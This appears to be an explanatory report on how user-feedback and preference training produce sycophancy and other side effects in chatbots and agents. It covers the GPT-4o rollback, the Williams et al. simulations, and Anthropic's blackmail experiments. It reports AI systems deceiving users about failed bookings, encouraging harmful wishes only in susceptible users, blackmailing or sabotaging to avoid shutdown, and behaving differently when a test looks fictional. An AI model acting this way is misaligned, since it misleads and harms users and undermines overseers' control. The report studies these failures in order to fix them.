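The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 got past a much longer series of checks. It combined several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It didn't estimate how much each change contributed.

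An invented example shows how two harmless-looking changes can do this. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one, and the primary reward scores the candid answer 1 point higher. Two changes to the training each favour the flattering answer by 0.6 points. With the formula for RLHF in the previous section and a penalty strength *β* of 0.2, the trained model flatters this often:

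| Training | Lead of the candid answer | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| With either change | 0.4 | 12% |
| With both changes | −0.2 | 73% |

Someone who tested the changes separately and added up the two increases would expect about 23%.

Besides flattering users, the real model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Its results generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, but none of the tests OpenAI ran before release specifically tracked sycophancy.

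The A/B test used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings, so those ratings were weak evidence that it had improved. Someone told that their angry message to a relative is justified may also press thumbs-up long before finding out how the relative reacts.

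Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the numbers were favourable, and the company released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. OpenAI says this change mitigated much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

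OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, hallucination and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### How far ratings are to blame

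Later research suggests that people's preferences only partly explain sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets of people's choices between chatbot answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

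Conversations in which users made invalid moral claims were a troubling exception. In Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote for the better of two answers, voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the margin was −2.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters resemble the users of a live product more closely than paid raters do, so a developer training on live ratings has reason to check these conversations separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on these choices, so the figures show only which answers such training would reward.

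*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three openly documented models. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest increases was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose by only 2 points during preference training and by 12 more in a later stage that rewarded answers a computer could check.

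These results mean that a developer who removes user ratings may still have a sycophantic model. They don't show what thumbs ratings did to GPT-4o, because these models learned from other data. Measuring sycophancy after each stage of training would show where it came from.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, on 60 opening messages in which the user was already leaning one way on a decision. Every model, on average, gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The paper found no significant trend since 2024.

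Giving more supporting arguments isn't always a fault, since the user may be right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a stricter measure, which counts agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Rates across 14 models ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but were generally older than the newest ones in the larger comparison. The two results are compatible, as leading models tend to favour the user's side but differ widely in how often they endorse something they should challenge.

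Evidence conflicts on whether newer models are more sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives three generations of Google's Gemini models mean sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the newest generation mostly reversed an earlier rise. Губайловский reports in a Russian news article, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, that Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, but that the tendency to agree with users had grown.

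Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark SycEval, points out that SycEval changes both the timing and the strength of a user's objection at once, so it is hard to tell which one affected the model. SycEval was one of the three benchmarks Yang and colleagues used.

It isn't clear that users want more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make economic and social decisions, some of them after talking to a chatbot. When the chatbot was instructed to be more sycophantic, people found it slightly less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same one again, though that second difference could be chance. The ordinary chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together, and the sycophantic one left them further apart than the ordinary one did. Users' preferences may be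 different when they want advice about personal troubles. Fortune (2026) covers a study in *Science* in which all 11 systems tested were sycophantic to some degree and gave advice that could damage relationships.

### When only some users get the bad answers

The GPT-4o update affected so many conversations that people noticed within days. A change confined to a few users would be much harder to catch. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulations how training on user approval can produce such a change.

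The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and began again. In some conversations, users sought support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. In others, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error but couldn't see it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

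In a more realistic version of the therapy-like conversations, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while treating everyone else appropriately. One trained chatbot gave very different advice to two users who differed only in these traits. The effect persisted in tests where the notes didn't mention gullibility, so the chatbot could also use other cues to identify susceptible users.

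The training rewards this kind of discrimination because encouragement earns a thumbs-up from a susceptible user and a thumbs-down from most others. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can please both, and so win more approval than one that treats everyone alike.

An invented example shows why an average score hides the problem. Suppose a chatbot encourages harmful plans in 1% of relevant conversations. After training, it does so in 80% of conversations with a susceptible 2% of users, and still in 1% of conversations with everyone else. The overall rate is

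**0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 80% ≈ 2.6%**

A tester would need about 1,100 conversations before training and 1,100 after it for an 80% chance of detecting this increase, using the same sample-size formula as for travel answers. Among susceptible users, the increase is 79 points, which a handful of conversations would reveal. If none of the test prompts show signs that the user is susceptible, the measured rate stays at 1% no matter how many prompts the tester uses.

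Williams and colleagues found much the same with real benchmarks. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Even when every user was susceptible, the scores often hardly changed.

The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so the results don't show that any commercial chatbot exploits its users. But information about a user does change how commercial models respond. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Developers should therefore repeat the same test message with user profiles that differ in one trait, and report the result for the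 worst-affected group as well as the average.

### Balancing and filtering the rewards

The simplest remedy for reward hacking is to give user ratings less weight. When Meta reduced the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1, the loss of helpfulness shrank by about 70%, but most of the gain in hearts disappeared too. The increase in farewells shrank least, by less than 40%.

Han and colleagues suggest combining the scores differently, so that an answer can earn credit for hearts only if its helpfulness score is already high. A goodbye would then be acceptable when the user is evidently leaving, but predicted hearts could not make up for saying it in reply to a greeting. They left this for future work, so its effect is unknown.

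In simulations by Williams and colleagues, adding safety examples did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data. The chatbot remained harmful in therapy-like conversations but scored better on standard benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence.

The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. It still didn't tell users that the booking had failed, and the filter was less likely to remove these conversations.

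Replacing users' ratings with an AI judge can bring the same bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI model write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One set of instructions told the judge to reward answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was factually wrong. The researchers trained a small Llama model to satisfy judges that promoted 20 such values, and judges that discouraged them. The rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the judges promoted the values and 36.9% when they discouraged them. The researchers had picked these values because they expected an effect, and 20 randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Checking a judge's instructions for phrases that reward agreement is still an easy precaution.

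### Testing traits that nobody rated

Developers can predict some side effects and test for them. Meta knew that reward models often favour longer answers, so it measured length and found a change of no more than 2%. A change in how often a model says goodbye is harder to predict. A developer could compare how often the old and new versions use every common phrase, along with simple features such as whether an answer ends in a question. This would have flagged "bye" without anyone thinking to look for it.

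Broad sets of tests can cover traits that word counts miss. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, uses 809 measures of how a chatbot's behaviour might affect people, such as whether it supports their learning or protects their privacy. In 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, the models showed desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 points in avoiding harm and by 15.9 in being helpful. A developer who tested only for good qualities would therefore miss much of the difference between models.

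The models' ranking changed with the weight given to each measure, so a developer should compare each measure separately before and after training. With hundreds of measures, some will appear to change by chance, so the developer should repeat any test that shows a decline before acting on the result. An AI judge scored the conversations, and most experts agreed with its verdict in 83% of the cases they reviewed.

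### Confining a written correction to where it applies

Stephan and colleagues tried to prevent over-reach during training instead of looking for it afterwards. Their method needs a correction in words, and it trains the model on the same three kinds of prompt that they use in their tests. GPT-4 writes the in-scope and near-scope prompts, and the unrelated ones come from a public dataset.

For each prompt within the scope, the chatbot writes an ordinary answer and then revises it to follow the correction. The revised answer becomes the preferred one in a training pair. For all other prompts, the method stores the chatbot's ordinary answer as the one to preserve. The training minimises

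**loss = DPO loss (pairs in scope) + *λ₁* × imitation loss (unrelated prompts) + *λ₂* × imitation loss (near-scope prompts)**

The imitation loss is the negative log of the probability that the new model gives the stored answer, and the two *λ* weights set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. This fills a gap in ordinary RLHF, whose penalty covers only the prompts used to teach the new behaviour.

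The researchers tested 100 corrections on Mistral-7B, a small language model. A perfect result would be 1 for following the correction and 0 for change outside its scope:

| Method | Following the correction | Change outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Imitating the revised answers, with protected examples | 0.37 | 0.13 |
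| DPO on pairs in scope only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Full method | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The full method reduced unwanted change by 70% compared with putting the correction in the prompt, far more than the 30% in the paper's summary, but it followed the correction about a sixth less well. With DPO alone, which doesn't use the protected examples, the model changed more outside the correction's scope than it improved within it.

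Protecting the model's other behaviour more strictly can weaken the correction. In another test, the researchers required the new model to match the old model's probabilities for every possible next word on prompts where the correction didn't apply, instead of just imitating the old model's answers. The new model then followed the correction much less well where it did apply.

A product will accumulate many corrections, and they could interfere with one another. Stephan and colleagues stored what the model learned from each correction as a separate set of small adjustments to its weights. For ten pairs of corrections, they added the two sets together, and the model followed both corrections about as well as when it learned each alone, with no more unwanted change. But they didn't test more than two corrections at once, and a product would collect far more. Storing corrections separately might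 also let a developer withdraw one that turns out badly without restoring the previous model, as OpenAI had to.

The method also relies on GPT-4 to guess the scope of the feedback. If the user wanted no emojis in any work email, but GPT-4 treats emails to colleagues as outside that scope, the training will preserve the emojis there. Showing the user a few of the generated prompts before training would be an easy way to catch this.

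## Testing whether chat feedback carries over to other languages and to agents

When a developer trains a chatbot on complaints about its English answers, the training changes the same weights the model uses to answer in Spanish and to send emails or edit files for someone. The correction could carry over to both the Spanish answers and the agent tasks, or to neither.

Most of the evidence on whether chat feedback carries over comes from examples that developers wrote or generated, and from paid raters or reward models. Little comes from ordinary users. Experiments with this data can show whether a preference that a model learned in one context changes its behaviour in another. They are weaker evidence about thumbs ratings and complaints, which are noisier and cluster in certain kinds of conversation. They also don't show whether people in the new context want the change. For example, people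 who write to a chatbot in Japanese may not share English speakers' complaint that it is too wordy.

### From English to other languages

Two experiments in 2024 showed that preference training in English alone could change a model's behaviour in other languages. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) trained Aya 23 8B, which handles 23 languages. They had two models from the AI company Cohere answer 50,000 English prompts, and a reward model ranked each pair of answers. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained model with the original on 200 questions in each language.

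The researchers tried two training methods, DPO on the fixed pairs and RLOO, a form of RLHF. They also tried spreading the 50,000 prompts over five languages. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won minus the percentage it lost.

| Training data | Method | Lead in English | Lead in languages not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | DPO | 18.5 | 2.0 |
| English only | RLOO | 9.0 | 7.3 |
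| Five languages | DPO | 22.0 | 3.8 |
| Five languages | RLOO | 25.0 | 19.4 |

With English-only data, the transfer ratio is about 0.11 for DPO and 0.81 for RLOO. The RLOO figure is very uncertain, because a lead of 9 points on 200 questions has a margin of error of about 13 points. It's safer to conclude that most of DPO's improvement stayed in English, and that adding four languages to RLOO helped the languages still missing from the data.

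Some of that extra help may have had little to do with people's preferences. For the non-English prompts, one answer in each pair was a machine translation from English, and the reward model ranked the translation lower 91% of the time. The model may therefore have learned to avoid stilted text that sounds translated, which would help in any language except English.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, studied a narrower correction. They used DPO to train several models on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They had the models continue about 1,000 provocative prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each. The share of prompts for which mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% before training to 3.9% after. For Llama 3, a larger model,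 it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. The researchers think the larger models improved less because the training updated under 2% of their weights.

They also looked inside mGPT to find out why an English correction worked elsewhere. Each layer of such a model contains thousands of neurons, and together the neurons add

**Σ *aⱼvⱼ*, where *aⱼ* = *f*(*kⱼ·x*)**

to the model's running representation of the text, *x*. The list of numbers *kⱼ* is the pattern that neuron *j* responds to, *aⱼ* is how strongly it responds, and *vⱼ* makes certain words more likely to come next. Li, Yong and Bach found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that responded to provocative prompts and promoted toxic words. Some promoted words with the same meaning in several languages at once. When the researchers turned these neurons down by hand, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Training on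 the English pairs had also made them less active in every language.

This explanation predicts weak transfer to languages that the model represents differently from English. Li, Yong and Bach tested this by measuring how well mGPT's internal representations could be used to match sentences with their English translations. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching worked better (a correlation of 0.73), and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, for which mGPT had seen the least text. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent by an automatic measure, and made the larger models' continuations less varied.

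Other tasks had shown much weaker transfer. In earlier studies reviewed by Li, Yong and Bach, preference training on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages. Training models to refuse malicious requests also carried over poorly, even to Chinese. One possible reason is that a model can avoid toxic words by suppressing a few neurons, but to refuse a harmful request it must first identify it as harmful in that language.

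### Languages in 2026

Refusal still transfers poorly between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that English-only training didn't make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Transfer was better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, reports that safety behaviour often degrades in languages with little training text.

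The review also describes evidence that models share some safety neurons across languages, just as mGPT shared toxic neurons. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found only a weak connection between prompts in low-resource languages and the internal patterns a model uses for safety in English. Both findings can be true if the sharing is strong among well-represented languages and weak elsewhere. The second finding is a correlation, so it doesn't establish what causes unsafe answers.

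A developer can also carry English preferences over to other languages through the reward model. In *CroCo*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) used a reward model built on a multilingual language model but trained only on English preference data. It picked the better of two answers 88.2% of the time on a benchmark covering 23 languages. The researchers translated prompts into six European languages and had a chatbot write 64 answers to each. They scored the answers with the reward model, then used DPO to train the chatbot on the best answer and a clearly worse one for each prompt. This can work even if the reward model scores every Danish answer too low, because DPO uses only which of the two answers is better.

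The gains were modest. One AI judge rated the trained version of EuroLLM-9B better than the original in 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language. For a smaller model, aya-3B, the range was 56% to 66% with the same judge but 47% to 55% with a second, which rated the trained version slightly worse than the original in Danish and English. In Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which the researchers had left out of training, EuroLLM-9B's test scores rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points. They fell by 5 to 8 points when the researchers instead trained the model to imitate translated answers.

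In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) avoided unreliable judges by using puzzles and other tasks whose answers a computer could check. They trained nine models separately in each of 11 languages. The table shows some of the average gains, in percentage points, on new examples of the training tasks.

| Language of training | Gain in English | Gain in French | Gain in Swahili | Gain in Korean |
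|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 25.9 | 21.8 | 17.3 | 23.5 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 24.6 | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.3 | 32.2 | 20.4 |

None of the models trained on Korean, but they improved almost as much in Korean as in the languages they trained on. Training in Spanish improved French performance nearly as much as training in French did (25.6 points). But training in English improved Swahili performance only about half as much as training in Swahili did.

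Some models got much worse at other kinds of task. Qwen3-4B lost an average of 20.7 points on hard mathematics in languages other than the one it had trained in, while gaining 0.5 on easy mathematics. Training in English mostly prevented the loss. Qwen3 chat models trained only in Swahili or Telugu became much worse at unfamiliar tasks with English content, though not when working in the training language. The usual penalty for departing from the old model might have limited the damage, but the researchers left it out. They also ran each experiment only once.

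A puzzle has the same answer in every language, but the right length or level of formality for a response may differ. Strong transfer in puzzle-solving is therefore weak evidence that a complaint about tone would carry over to other languages, or that it should. A developer would need to ask speakers of each language what they want and test each language separately instead of relying on an average across languages.

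### When a model refuses in words but acts anyway

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a file editor. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is structured text that the surrounding software carries out. The developer adds short descriptions of the available tools, called tool definitions, to the model's prompt.

A model that has learned to refuse a harmful request in chat may still carry it out when given tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found, using 2,304 prompts, that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its behaviour with tools. In the worst cases, models carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. The internal signal that accompanies a refusal was weaker during tool use in four of five models. Restoring it prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the five, so the weaker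 signal can't fully explain them.

Training on written refusals can still reduce harmful tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), it reduced them by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three models, although the training examples contained no tool calls. But each figure comes from a single training run, and other runs were inconclusive. A developer who has corrected a model's answers in chat therefore has to test what the model does with tools as well.

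### Why Claude's chat training wasn't enough

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own models. In 2025, it published tests in which a model worked as an email agent with a strong goal at a fictional company. In one test, the model learned from the emails that the fictional company was about to shut it down and that the employee responsible was having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes resorted to blackmail.

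Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the problem to gaps in Claude's safety training. The great majority of the data that taught Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat-based RLHF data without tool use. That was enough when people mostly used Claude for chat, but it didn't prepare the model for situations where it could act.

The researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. Before the remedies, the rate was 22%.

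They first tried the most direct approach, which was to have Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and keep about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did nothing wrong. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct only to 15%. Choosing the transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was also poor at assessing behaviour in such situations. A reward model trained on user ratings may likewise predict approval of chat answers well but judge an agent's actions badly.

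Next, the researchers changed how the AI in the transcripts explained itself. They gave it extra instructions when it generated the responses, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, then removed those instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both the original and new transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to discuss its values and explain why the harmful option was wrong. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%.

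The third approach consisted of chats in which a user asked for advice on a dilemma, with no scenarios in which an AI faced one itself. In one chat, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to disrupt more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses what caused an earlier blackout and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the decision to the people responsible.

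| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, good conduct with reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| More near-copies with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice chats therefore worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, on which training with the near-copies of the tests had brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, had a blackmail rate close to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. If Anthropic had checked only the blackmail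 test, it would have overestimated how broadly the correction generalised.

This effect evidently depended more on the quality of the answers than on the conversations being about ethics. Claude drafted an answer to each request for advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Without the rewriting, misconduct was 19%, hardly lower than with no extra training.

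This suggests that a complaint with a reason could be much more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down. The reason in "Don't email my boss without asking, because I may have promised her something else" could also apply to calendar invitations and payments. But the reasons in Anthropic's data came from Claude and its constitution, and these experiments haven't shown that users' own reasons would work as well.

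### Adding tools that the model never needs

Kutasov and colleagues also tested an easier change. They added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chats they used for reinforcement learning, in which users made harmful requests or tried to get round Claude's safeguards. The users' messages stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them.

The model improved faster on the agent tests when the researchers mixed these altered chats with the originals, a difference they describe as small but significant. Because they changed the tool definitions and the system prompts together, the experiment can't show which change helped. The model may have learned from the original chats to be careful when it has no tools, and the altered chats may have made the absence of tools a less reliable cue for being careful.

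A developer who trains on rated conversations could do the same without collecting more ratings. But this would be a poor idea for ratings that depend on the chatbot having no tools. A user may like an answer that explains how to book a train when the chatbot can't book one, and dislike the same answer from an agent that can.

### Falling back on habits from pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, its initial training on a large amount of text. Claude may have treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does, with an AI that turns on its makers.

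They considered two other explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or bad habits might have spread from training in other skills. In either case, more of the same training should have made the model worse, but its behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model relied more on its older habits when playing another character.

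The researchers then tried to change the habits themselves by training models on documents that resembled pretraining text, including discussions of Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This experiment used a different starting model and only the blackmail test, so the figures aren't comparable with the earlier fall from 22%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks, which reduced misconduct further.

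These results make the fallback explanation plausible but don't prove it. Stories about well-behaved AIs might improve a model's conduct even if its bad conduct had another cause, just as a painkiller can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of painkillers. The researchers also don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of them to show psychological skills such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

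If the explanation is right, ordinary feedback is also limited, because users can rate a model's behaviour only in situations they encounter. Rare situations, such as an agent discovering a crime in somebody's files, may receive no ratings. The model's behaviour would then depend on pretraining and on any general principles the developer had taught it.

### Teaching a model what the examples mean

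*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, tested whether documents can determine which lesson a model learns from later examples. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, the method trains the model on synthetic documents about its specification, a statement of how it should behave and why.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same chats, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. The chats didn't reveal the reason for these preferences. Before the fine-tuning, one copy had been trained on documents that explained them by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

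A dislike of the push-up video is just as ambiguous. In this experiment, an explanation given before the feedback resolved the ambiguity.

The researchers then applied the method to agents. They fine-tuned two Qwen models on single-exchange chats that followed a specification about self-preservation, and tested them as email agents that might be replaced. The rates of misconduct were:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
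|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the specification, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the chats alone came close to this result. But the advantage of adding the documents shrank with much more fine-tuning. After training on up to 80,000 chats with written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B showed almost no misconduct with or without the documents. The documents are therefore most useful when examples are scarce, as complaints about any one behaviour often are.

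Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. After training on bare rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did so 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

### One company and a few fictional scenarios

Anthropic designed the blackmail tests, trained the models, generated most of the data with Claude and measured the results. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other companies' models may respond differently, and that details they didn't document may matter. The midtraining study is easier for outsiders to check because it used openly available models and the researchers published their code. But it shares several authors with the Claude study and uses the same family of tests.

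The tests cover only a few fictional scenarios, so a score near zero doesn't show that a model would behave well in a real job. A model may also recognise that a scenario is fictional and act differently as a result. Kutasov and colleagues reduced one version of this problem by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenarios. Developers of newer models can't easily do the same, because those models' training data may include descriptions of the blackmail test and its right answer.

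In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that leading models from several companies still took harmful actions in some simulated jobs.

### From one agent task to another

Even feedback on an agent's own work may not carry over to its other work. Two studies in 2026 trained agents by reinforcement learning in one simulated environment and tested them in others. The reward was an automatic score for completing the task, which is more reliable than a user's opinion, so the results probably overstate how well training on user ratings would carry over.

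*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning in five environments with two sizes of Qwen2.5. Training carried over well within an environment. When the larger model practised only on easy tasks in a simulated web shop, its score on hard ones rose from 17 to 78. Training carried over much less to other environments, where the average gain was 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with about 51 and 41 points in the training environments. The transfer ratios were therefore roughly 0.07 and 0.08.

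The averages conceal large differences. These are the larger model's scores in the web shop after training elsewhere:

| Training environment | Score in the web shop |
|---|---|
| None | 28.6 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | 47.1 |
| Crafting items in a game | 38.3 |
| Household tasks | 34.3 |
| Moving around a simple grid world | 10.3 |

Searching for facts probably helped with shopping because both require good search terms and picking out details from long pages. The grid world listed the available actions at every step. The researchers think the agent struggled in the shop because it had come to depend on that list, which the shop didn't provide.

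Training in several environments worked better. An agent that learned the web shop and then the crafting game scored 82.5 in the game, slightly more than an agent trained only on the game, and its shopping score hardly changed. Training on a mixture of all five environments also gave good results in each. A developer who wants feedback to improve many kinds of agent work should therefore collect some on each kind instead of a lot on one.

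In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that training Llama 3.1 8B in one of several environments usually lowered its success in the others. After training in the web shop, for example, its success at household tasks dropped from 25.8% to 10.8%. The two studies used different models, which may explain some of the disagreement. Liu, Guan and colleagues had also given their model some practice in the web shop beforehand, so when its success there fell after training elsewhere, it was partly losing a skill it had only just learned.

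How realistic the training tasks were didn't predict how well the training would carry over. Training on a box-pushing puzzle preserved other skills better than training on realistic household tasks did. The researchers suspected that agents benefit from practising with a lot of information to sort through, so they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions the agent read. This raised success at household tasks after web-shop training from 10.8% to 17.8%, still below the level before training. The added details improved the average result in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, by between 6% and 43%.

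The irrelevant details resemble the unused tools in Anthropic's chats. In both cases, training included material the model had to ignore, and the model then did better in unfamiliar settings. One experiment measured task success and the other measured misconduct, so the similarity is only a hint that varied surroundings help feedback carry over.

Liu, Guan and colleagues also tried to protect old skills by first training the model to imitate examples from three of the environments. With this imitation training, reinforcement learning on the box-pushing puzzle reduced success in the web shop by 11%, compared with 56% without it. But the examples didn't include the puzzle, and when the researchers used reinforcement learning in the web shop instead, success at the puzzle fell by 36% with the imitation training and rose by 2% without it.
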